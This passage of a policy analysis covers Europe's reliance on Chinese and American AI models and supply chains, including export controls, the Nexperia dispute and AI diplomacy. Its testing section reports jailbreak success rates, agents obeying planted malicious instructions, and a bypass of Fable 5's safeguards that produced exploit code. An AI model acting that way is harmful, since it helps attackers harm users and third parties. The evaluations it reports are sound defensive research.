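or about a third of the level at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, but because R1 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet them. A larger successor could cross the threshold and bring the full set of duties. If a European company builds a high-risk product on a Chinese model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, that company is responsible for making the product comply.

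### What testers found

The most widely cited test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results also apply to local use. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In a simulated office, agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material, for example by sending phishing emails. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models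 did.

The Trump administration had ordered the evaluation in a plan to promote American AI abroad, so results from outside government are useful. Researchers at Cisco, an American company that sells AI security products, and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1 in January 2025. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from a public collection and used an automated method to rephrase each one until the model complied.

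| Model | Developer | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

The sample is small, but 50 successes in 50 attempts make a true success rate below about 94% unlikely. Meta's model did almost as badly as R1, which suggests that the weakness depends on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards and has little to do with the developer's nationality.

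Political censorship is more specific to China. The American start-up Promptfoo tested R1 with 1,360 questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. For about 85% of them, R1 refused to answer or gave a stock official response. Promptfoo chose the questions to find censorship, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. Users can remove some of the bias by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts to answer politically sensitive questions.

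In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that irrelevant political details in a request could make DeepSeek's R1 write less secure code. Without such details, 19% of the programs it wrote had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the raw weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference. The company suspected an unintended effect of political training and found no proof of sabotage. A European company that never mentions Tibet in its requests may be unaffected, but it could not have predicted this flaw from the model's scores on standard coding tests.

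These tests all come from American organisations and cover models from 2025, which DeepSeek has since replaced. European results are still to come. In *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models, and that the Commission's research centre is studying Chinese, American and European models together. The centre runs them on its own secure computers and did not ask the developers for special access. The Commission has no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work.

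### The proposal on high-risk suppliers

The most far-reaching European measure against Chinese technology began with telecoms equipment. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let it exclude suppliers because of their ties to a foreign state, even if their products had no known flaw. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, a law firm's summary, describes three steps:

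1. The EU assesses "non-technical risk", the likelihood that a foreign government could use a supplier to disrupt services or obtain data.
2. The Commission names high-risk suppliers. It could name a country as a concern, in which case every supplier based there or controlled from there would count as high-risk.
3. The EU restricts those suppliers, for example by shutting them out of public contracts or making customers remove their products.

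The rules would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, public administration, manufacturing and research. Fines could reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Mobile network operators would have at most 36 months after the supplier list is published to remove key components. About 32% of the EU's 5G radio equipment comes from suppliers that the plan could affect.

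The proposal's effect on AI is less clear. Global Times wrote that it covers AI models as well as hardware. Hogan Lovells' list of affected technology includes cloud services, medical devices and semiconductors, but not AI models. A model built into hospital software could still count as a component. The proposal would also allow bans on sending data to certain countries, which would affect DeepSeek's online service but not locally run copies.

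In the last week of November 2026, governments dropped the most contentious part, the power to name whole countries, for fear of Chinese retaliation, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The Netherlands had warned in written comments that the EU should weigh possible reprisals, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that the power to act against individual companies remains, so Huawei could still be excluded. The change matters to AI developers because naming China would have made DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot high-risk all at once, whereas the Commission would now have to make a case against each of them.

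The full Parliament is due to vote on the law in March 2027, after its industry committee votes in January, according to an April timetable seen by Tar and Newman (2026). Parliament could try to restore the clause. Dutch member Bart Groothuis has argued that refusing to name adversaries weakens the EU's influence. Several governments also doubt that the EU has the legal power to exclude suppliers on security grounds. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* notes that an adviser to the EU's top court recently affirmed that national security is a matter for the member states.

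### China's charge of protectionism

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, made the same argument about EU powers in its April 2026 comments. It also said the proposal could break World Trade Organization rules against treating one country's suppliers worse than another's, and threatened countermeasures. Huawei objected to excluding suppliers based on their country of origin rather than technical evidence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026).

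The Global Times article extended the accusation to the AI Act, calling its fines and certification requirements a barrier that gives Europe an unfair advantage. This is hard to accept, because the Act sets the same duties for American developers, who have far more European customers to lose, and Mistral lobbied against it. R1 also falls below the Act's strictest tier. The complaint is stronger against the supplier proposal, because "non-technical risk" depends on a supplier's home government, and a supplier cannot remove it through better engineering. The Commission answers that the danger comes from that government. China is also a weak advocate for open AI markets, since it requires official approval for public chatbots and has not approved ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

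### How much European companies use them

Few German companies say they use Chinese AI models. *KI aus China?* (2026), a release from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, calls them practically a non-issue for the country's businesses. Bitkom surveyed 603 companies, and etailment reports that among those using AI, 76% use OpenAI, 35% Microsoft Copilot, 28% Google's Gemini, 2% DeepSeek, 1% Alibaba's Qwen and 0% Mistral. DeepSeek's share amounts to at most about twelve companies. The etailment article attributes the low numbers to concerns about privacy and cybersecurity.

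The survey probably misses some use, because a company can buy software without knowing which model it contains. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about this. Large companies with their own engineers also behave differently from the average firm. Siemens uses models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai alongside American models and Mistral, according to Realtid's *Företag i väst väljer kinesisk AI*. Stanciuc mentions a Politico report that a large German technology firm had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models.

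Developers are much more willing to use Chinese models. In an August 2025 survey of more than 1,000 users worldwide by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 87% of EU respondents were willing to do so. Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* reports that more than half of the American and EU respondents would use them only if they ran on infrastructure outside China.

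Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach many models through one account, suggest that use of Chinese models grew rapidly worldwide. Chinese open models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter's traffic during 2025 and reached nearly 30% in their best weeks. The South China Morning Post reported the higher figure that December as their share of global use. By September 2026 the share of American models on OpenRouter had fallen from around 70% to about 30% in a year, according to an opinion article in The Brussels Times. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while most large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Microsoft, so these figures are weak evidence about European business as a whole.

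### A way out of dependence, or a new one

The Economist's editorial argues for using Chinese models because they are good enough for most purposes and a company that holds the weights can keep using them if the developer goes bankrupt. They would also give European companies an alternative if Washington restricted access to American models, which the quarrel over Greenland made more plausible. European companies would still need Nvidia's chips, as the editorial concedes, so Chinese models would not protect them from restrictions on American hardware.

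MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, sees a risk that Europe will quickly come to depend on Chinese models as the basis for its own AI development. It describes low prices and free downloads as a strategy to win global market share, and warns that European engineers could end up improving Chinese systems. A developer can also keep its next model closed after customers have built their products around the previous one.

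A company that holds the weights would lose only future improvements, unlike a customer cut off from a cloud service, who would lose access to the model. At the recent pace of progress, a model without updates would fall well behind within a year, which matters far more to a software company than to an insurer that uses it to sort claims. A company can limit the risk by testing several models on its own tasks and building its software so that models are easy to replace. Siemens limits it by using several suppliers. Switching costs more once a company has retrained a model on its own data, because it must repeat the training and testing on the replacement.

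Open models can serve as insurance for Europe as a whole only if new ones keep being released. In October 2026, Mistral presented its Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model built outside China. It would give European companies an alternative to Chinese models if it is close enough to them in capability. They may need one because Beijing has been planning its own limits on exports of Chinese models.

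## When supplies to Europe were restricted, 2025 and 2026

China published its plan to control exports of AI models in October 2026. In the previous 21 months, foreign governments had four times restricted supplies that Europe's AI developers or manufacturers need, or announced that they would. The United States was responsible for two of the five cases and China for three. Only one, over the chipmaker Nexperia, was a reaction to a European government's action.

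### American chips, sorted by country

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced American AI chips with few limits, while China, Russia and some twenty other countries could buy almost none. Other countries could buy chips up to a national cap. Ten EU members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, were in the top tier. The other seventeen, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, were in the middle tier.

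The cap for a middle-tier country was equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 2025 to 2027 combined. A government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could apply for a special status that exempted them from the national caps, as long as they kept no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A public "gigafactory" in Poland with 100,000 processors would have used up even a doubled cap, while Microsoft could have expanded in Portugal under the special status. The rule thus favoured the largest cloud companies, nearly all of them American, over European public projects.

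Two European commissioners objected on the day of publication, arguing that the United States had its own economic and security reasons to sell chips to the whole EU. The limits were to apply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would drop them. The rule never blocked a delivery to Europe, but it left investors in seventeen countries uncertain for four months.

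Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. The second reason resembles Europe's complaint, but the EU had made no threat, and Nvidia had lobbied hard against the rule. Withdrawing the rule did not guarantee supply. *Submission to the European Commission's public consultation for the Chips Act*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points to the proposed GAIN Act, which would give American buyers priority for chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Trump's approach as more transactional than Biden's, because a country's ability to train its own frontier models may come to depend on White House approval.

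### Rare earths and gallium

Rare earths are a group of seventeen metals. Manufacturers use some of them to make the very strong magnets that car motors, drones and chipmaking machines need. Europe buys nearly all of these magnets from China.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The rule covered exports to every country, so European companies had to apply too. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. In early June the European car-parts association CLEPA reported that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of several hundred applications and that several production lines in Europe had stopped. Exports recovered over the summer as officials worked through the applications.

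A second round came in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they hold at least half the shares, and on 9 October China's commerce ministry issued new controls (Cui, 2025, *Chinese Top Trade Expert*). Beijing could therefore present its controls as a reply, though officials had probably drafted such detailed rules earlier.

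One of them, Announcement No. 62 (2025), required a licence to export the technology for mining, refining or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. It also covered helping to set up, maintain or repair a production line, and it applied to Chinese citizens and companies and to anyone in China. A European firm building its own magnet factory would have needed Beijing's permission to use a Chinese engineer's know-how. The United States had similarly barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories in 2022.

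Announcement No. 61 went further, as many goods made outside China would have needed a Chinese licence from December 2025 if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. Officials were to decide case by case on applications for making chips of 14 nanometres or finer, or for developing AI with possible military uses. This might have given China a say over ASML's deliveries to Taiwan. A commentary from the Shanghai Bar Association (2025) described the two announcements as strengthening the extraterritorial reach of Chinese export controls, and they do resemble the American foreign direct product rule.

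Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October. Europe had not started the dispute and took no part in the talks, but China suspended the October controls for a year for Europe as well as the United States. China kept the licence requirements it had introduced in April.

Licensing can also stop supplies without a formal ban. China makes about 90% of the world's gallium, a metal used in power chips and radar. Its ban on gallium exports applied only to the United States, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Nov. 10)* (2025) reports that Beijing suspended it until 27 November 2026. Yet SEMI Europe, a chip industry association, reports in its *EU Policy Brief* (2026) that China exported only 3 kilograms of gallium worldwide in April 2026, and that European buyers went two months without meaningful supplies. Germany had been the only recipient in January and February. In May, 6,000 of the 6,200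 kilograms exported went to Japan.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes billions of diodes, transistors and other simple chips. They often cost a few cents each, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and ships them to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts them up and packages the chips.

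In summer 2025, according to Bruegel, Nexperia began moving production know-how from the Netherlands to China and placing outsized orders with WingSkySemi, a struggling Chinese chip firm. On 30 September the Dutch government invoked an emergency supply law from 1952. It froze Nexperia's assets and gained the power to block management decisions, but did not take ownership of the company. An Amsterdam court then removed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

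The United States played an indirect part. Wingtech had been on an American blacklist since December 2024, so the ownership rule of 29 September extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to get an exemption. The Dutch government maintained that it had acted because of the company's conduct and that the timing was a coincidence.

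On 4 October China banned exports of the chips packaged in Dongguan. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reports that some European companies had to suspend production because they had no alternative supplier. China began granting exemptions for civilian use in early November. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

Supplies did not return to normal immediately. Nexperia's Dutch managers had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October during a dispute with the local management, and in mid-November customers were still looking for ways to get chips from one half of the company to the other. The court's removal of the chief executive also outlasted the government's order, so Beijing did not get everything it wanted.

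Bruegel's lesson for industrial policy from the affair is that China could cut off the supply even though the wafers came from a factory in Germany, because it controlled a later and much cheaper stage of production.

### Two American models go dark

Until 2026 these disputes concerned chips and materials. On 9 June that year Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models.

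American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered German engineers in San Francisco as well as Berlin, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

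The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order kept Europeans from using an American model for something a Chinese model could do equally well.

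On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, less than three weeks after the shutdown. Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 at that point, and in September its successor was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

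Anthropic and the American government settled the matter between themselves. The company added a filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. European officials held talks in Washington about the order, but the published terms give no foreign government a role.

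There is no published estimate of the shutdown's cost to Europe, but the direct damage was probably small. Few companies can have built products on Fable 5 in the three days it had been on sale, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A similar order covering models that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more harm. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers to consider how they would check users' nationality. If they can do that next time, a shutdown could affect only foreigners, and Washington would face fewer complaints from American customers.

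### China's draft list

China was already considering similar restrictions. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* relays a Reuters report that the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's top AI models. In May, a panel of Chinese experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers would keep the most sensitive frontier models inside China or not release them.

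The official draft of 16 October is milder than that. Announcement No. 48 (2026), from China's commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of exports that China bans or licenses. Five are in biomedicine, 12 in solar power and 23 in AI. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans would cover tools that generate malicious code, AI agents for defence and other highly sensitive systems, and models trained on "core data", the most protected category in Chinese law.

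Licences would be necessary for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines this entry with the size test, so a large model trained on ordinary data would not need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the two as independent, so a large model would need a licence whatever its training data.

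No Chinese model had met the first test by late October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The most heavily trained ones had used about a fifth of that amount. The second test already catches four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The difference comes from the way Chinese developers save computing power, by building very large models that use only a small part of themselves at a time. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, 95 billion are active at once. With the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token, it would reach 10^26 only after training on

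10^26 / (6 × 95 × 10^9) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

or 175 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek-V3 learned from.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and a model could qualify by doing well on a single narrow measure.

### What the draft would mean for open weights

The effect on a European customer would depend on how the model reaches Europe. The table summarises the commerce ministry's published answers on models that would need a licence.

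| How the model reaches a European user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| New weights that the developer releases openly | Automatic licence |
| Weights supplied to one customer, who runs them abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Chinese app, website or programming interface | Not covered |

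Some commentary has overstated the draft's effect. The ministry has promised to license open releases more or less on filing, and Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) cites that promise in the draft's defence. El Español's *¿Qué lecciones debería extraer Europa del creciente control que China ejerce* (2026) nevertheless concludes that foreigners would be able to use new open-weight models only on Chinese clouds. The draft covers chip designs, and the ministry says it excludes products made with a listed technology, yet El Español also expects limits on exports of Huawei's AI chips.

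The final text could differ from the draft, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ministry has not published all the details of its simplified procedures. Even with an automatic licence, a developer has to inform the state before releasing a model, and officials who receive every application can later start to refuse some. A model trained on core data could presumably not be released at all. For now, the draft would leave European companies free to download most new Chinese models, but it would give Beijing a quick way to block future releases.

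The draft would be hardest on a bank or hospital that wants a Chinese developer to install a private version of its best model on the customer's machines. It would have the least effect on Chinese online services, which worry Europe's data-protection authorities most.

Part of the system has been in force since 16 October. Chinese companies must now register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or before its owner comes under foreign control. The rule on foreign control follows the case of Manus, a start-up founded in China. Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion, but Beijing then ordered it to give the company up. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, which may include open releases, according to ChinaTalk.

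Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not issued a final list by early December. The draft exempts models that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly. They could also keep new models just under 2 trillion parameters, although Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion.

Beijing describes the draft as routine and aimed at no particular country. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the analyst Lian Jye Su instead interprets it as a response to Western demands for technological sovereignty. American rules probably influenced the draft too, since its threshold of 10^26 calculations is the one Biden's officials used, and the ministry says it consulted international practice.

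### The technology sovereignty package

The Commission presented its "tech sovereignty" package on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, so it was responding to Nexperia and the chip disputes, not to the loss of a model. The package contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, and strategies for open-source software and for AI in the energy sector. Parliament and the Council must agree on both laws before they take effect.

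The first Chips Act attracted €52 billion of investment by the Commission's count, but the EU's share of world chip production is still only about 10.5%. ASML has estimated that reaching the old target of 20% would take more than €250 billion. The Commission now hopes to mobilise €120 billion of public and private money by 2035, including about €30 billion for Europe's first cutting-edge foundry.

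To deal with sudden shortages, the proposal includes a platform where companies would share information, meant to detect supply problems early, and a crisis plan that the Commission would produce in 2027. It would also let public buyers of chips for essential services consider security of supply as well as price. The cloud law is supposed to create demand for European chips by speeding up data centre construction and grading cloud services on four levels that determine which ones public bodies may buy.

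None of this would have kept Fable 5 running. The cloud law might reduce the harm from a future order if it led public bodies to use services that no foreign government can switch off, but those bodies would still need a good enough model to run on them.

### Pax Silica and the American offer

The EU also moved closer to the United States. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and critical supply chains, along with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. On the trip to Washington, the Dutch trade minister complained about the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American controls to ASML's machines. Joining evidently did not settle that dispute, since Congress was close to passing the bill in December.

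The same month, Washington offered the EU a partnership on AI. The one-page draft statement gave few details, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Bulgarian business site Investor.bg. It proposed joint investment, cooperation on research and on exporting complete packages of AI infrastructure and software to partner countries, and rules that support innovation. Some European governments suspected the main purpose was to promote American AI. Their doubts are understandable, because the offer came weeks after the United States cut foreigners off from two models, and the reported contents include no guarantee of access.

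There is still a case for both arrangements, because Europe will depend on American chips and models for years whether or not it signs anything, and members of a group may hear of new restrictions earlier and have a better chance of getting exemptions. An agreement would be worth more to Europe if it committed Washington to give notice before withdrawing a model, or to let existing customers keep using it during talks.

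### Indispensable instead of self-sufficient

Bruegel and the Centre for Future Generations think Europe should stop trying to make every kind of chip and concentrate on products that nobody else can replace. Bruegel expects such products to help in three ways. Other governments would need Europe's cooperation for some of their plans, as the United States needs Dutch help to keep lithography machines from China. Europe could threaten to retaliate if someone cut off its supplies. And countries that rely on European goods would have a commercial interest in keeping Europe supplied.

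The Centre proposes that the EU protect ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf and the Belgian research institute imec, and invest in technologies that could become the next bottlenecks. These include advanced packaging, which joins several chips in one module, and photonics, which moves data between chips with light. The Commission would compel companies to report whom they depend on and who depends on them, and would hire specialists to analyse the answers. The US Commerce Department was able to hire more than 140 people for its own chip programme. The EU would also prepare a list of possible countermeasures, agree in advance on what would trigger them, and set up a fund for European companies that suffer as a result.

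The Chips Act 2.0 partly takes this approach by extending support to equipment, materials and packaging. But the planned foundry follows the older idea of self-sufficiency, and Bruegel considers leading-edge production in the EU unrealistic in the near future. The foundry's defenders can answer that controlling a bottleneck helps Europe bargain for chips, but that it would need its own factory if bargaining failed.

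Europe's leverage from ASML also has weaknesses. Withholding the company's machines would be Europe's main threat, but ASML relies on American parts, so Washington can retaliate against it. Withholding an essential product gives customers a reason to develop a substitute, as Beijing is trying to do with lithography. And if the EU withheld the machines to protect all 27 members, the Netherlands would bear most of the cost.

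### When counter-leverage worked

| Case | How long it lasted | Known effect in Europe | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip tiers | Never applied | No blocked deliveries | A change of policy in Washington |
| Rare-earth licences, April 2025 | Still in force after the October truce | Some production lines stopped | Shortage eased as China approved more licences |
| Rare-earth controls, October 2025 | About a month | No measured losses | The truce between Trump and Xi |
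| Nexperia | About five weeks, with disruption afterwards | Some companies suspended production | Chinese exemptions, then the Dutch retreat |
| Fable 5 | Less than three weeks | No estimate | A settlement between Anthropic and Washington |
| China's draft list | Not yet final | Registration by Chinese exporters only | Undecided |

Pressure from the other side clearly changed a government's policy in two of these cases, though Europe did not apply the pressure in either. China's export ban pushed the Dutch government to suspend its order, and the United States and China each had enough leverage over the other that both stepped back in October 2025.

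China's threat against the Dutch worked because it took effect within weeks, one ministry could start and stop it, and it hurt China far less than it hurt European carmakers. The Dutch side could also withhold supplies, since the plant in Dongguan needed wafers from Hamburg. But stopping the wafers hurt one Chinese factory and prolonged the shortage in Europe.

Europe's strongest threat is that ASML could stop servicing its machines. A chip factory would start to lose output only 12 to 18 months later, whereas Fable 5 was available again in under three weeks. The threat might still deter a government planning a long cut-off, such as a lasting ban on chip sales. It would be of little use against a sudden order with a narrow purpose, and carrying it out against the United States would harm factories in Arizona and Taiwan that make the chips Europe buys.

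These cases cannot show whether indispensability would work, because no European government withheld ASML's machines or any comparable product in response. They suggest that being able to hold out for a few months matters as much as being able to retaliate. Stockpiling simple chips is cheap. If a car needs 500 Nexperia-type parts at 3 cents each, or €15 per car, a six-month reserve for the roughly 11 million cars that EU factories build each year would cost about €80 million, compared with €30 billion for the planned foundry. The real cost would be higher, since carmakers use many different parts and would have to store the right ones. With such a reserve, assembly lines could have kept running into the spring of 2026 while the Dutch government kept its order in force.

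## The case for engagement and its record, 2023 to 2026

Stockpiles and threats of retaliation may help Europe when a foreign government cuts off supplies, but they can't help when a powerful AI system goes wrong in another country. Since 2023 European governments have signed several declarations about that danger, and China has signed some of them. In autumn 2026 the United States and China set up talks of their own. The EU meets Chinese ministers regularly about trade, but has no publicly known official channel with Beijing devoted to AI safety.

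### The argument for talking to China

An AI model that escapes its developer's control, or helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, can do harm on another continent. Chinese developers are months behind American ones, and anyone can download many of their models, so rules that applied only to Western companies would miss a large part of the risk.

Chinese and European delegates made this case in Hangzhou in September 2026, at a round table of the two sides' economic and social councils, which only advise on policy. According to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (2026), Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese employers' representative, said that no country could manage the risks alone or stop them at its border. Miao Wei, a former Chinese industry minister, wanted more safety research and closer police cooperation against cross-border crime involving AI.

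Some useful rules may not need China's agreement. According to Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so rules for a few American companies would cover the most capable systems for now. China's agreement still matters, partly because the US government will not restrict those companies while Chinese ones remain unrestricted.

Supporters of talks also hope to prevent misunderstandings. American AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026. Suppose a Chinese agent did the same to a European electricity company during a crisis over Taiwan. The company's engineers would see a skilled intrusion from Chinese servers and might take it for an attack by the Chinese state. A call from Beijing could correct the mistake, but Beijing might not call, and the Europeans might not believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon,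 China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. An attacker could also pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident, so a useful channel would have to carry evidence, such as the agent's activity logs.

China's leaders say they want cooperation. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Xi Jinping used a speech in July 2026 to call for AI to stay under human control and to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI. The second point amounts to a complaint about export controls, so Beijing seems to want fewer restrictions as well as more safety.

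Chinese state media often give space to Europeans who favour engagement. Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) argues that the only open question is where and how the two should cooperate. In Beijing Review's *Why China and Europe Must Collaborate on AI* (2026), Jeppe Søe, a former deputy speaker of the Danish parliament, says that the two sides can overcome their misperceptions of each other. In China Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026), Charles Michel, a former president of the European Council, lists technological capacity, competitiveness and a place in the future economy as shared aims. Rivals share those aims too, so his list does little to show that cooperation would work.

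### The argument against

Safety research is hard to separate from the rest of AI research. Engineers can train a better hacking tool using a test that checks whether a model finds software flaws, and a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably is as useful to an army as to a hospital. Critics of engagement fear that European experts would give away dual-use knowledge in the name of safety.

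Governments can limit this risk by choosing what to share. They could agree on what counts as a serious incident, or on when a developer should stop and test, without exchanging the tests themselves. Even that carries some risk, because spies can use a report that a model has passed a dangerous threshold to identify which model is worth stealing.

China's support for Russia is a political objection to engagement, because new talks on AI could suggest to Beijing that it can help Russia with few consequences. In June 2026 the EU's trade commissioner received China's commerce minister in Brussels, two weeks after Kaja Kallas accused Beijing of enabling Russia's war. Jorge Toledo, the EU's ambassador to China, had told a conference in May that "dialogue remains necessary, but dialogue alone is not enough", according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key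 divisions*.

Defenders of talks can point to May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on nuclear missiles while Moscow was arming North Vietnam against American troops. Both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and they reached agreement without settling their other disputes. But each had missiles to give up, whereas the EU has few frontier models to limit and would have to offer something else.

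China might also use talks to gain time or to divide the EU. Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat at Renmin University, gave critics some support in The Straits Times' *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*. He praised the new trade consultations for letting both sides "exchange space for time", meaning contain tensions now and wait for better conditions to resolve them. He also expected Beijing to court Germany and France and use differences within the bloc. He was discussing trade, but the same tactics would work in talks on AI.

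Refusing to talk would not prevent this, because Beijing already deals with member states individually. After Foreign Minister Wang Yi toured Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway in July 2026, his ministry said the four had agreed to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026). Talks at EU level would at least give all 27 members the same record of what China had promised. They would delay Europe only if it suspended other measures during them, and in June 2026 it both imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and opened trade talks.

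The objections are strongest against joint research on dangerous capabilities and much weaker against an emergency contact for AI incidents, which requires little technical exchange and can exist alongside sanctions.

### From Bletchley to the UN panel

| Declaration or agreement | EU and its members | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The EU and 6 members | Signed | Signed | No |
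| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | The EU and most members | No | Signed | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Apparently none | No | Signed | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Commission president and 8 members | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 3 members | No | No | No |

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite objections at home. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies on government testing of new models. China also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. One Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined the voluntary safety commitments companies made there.

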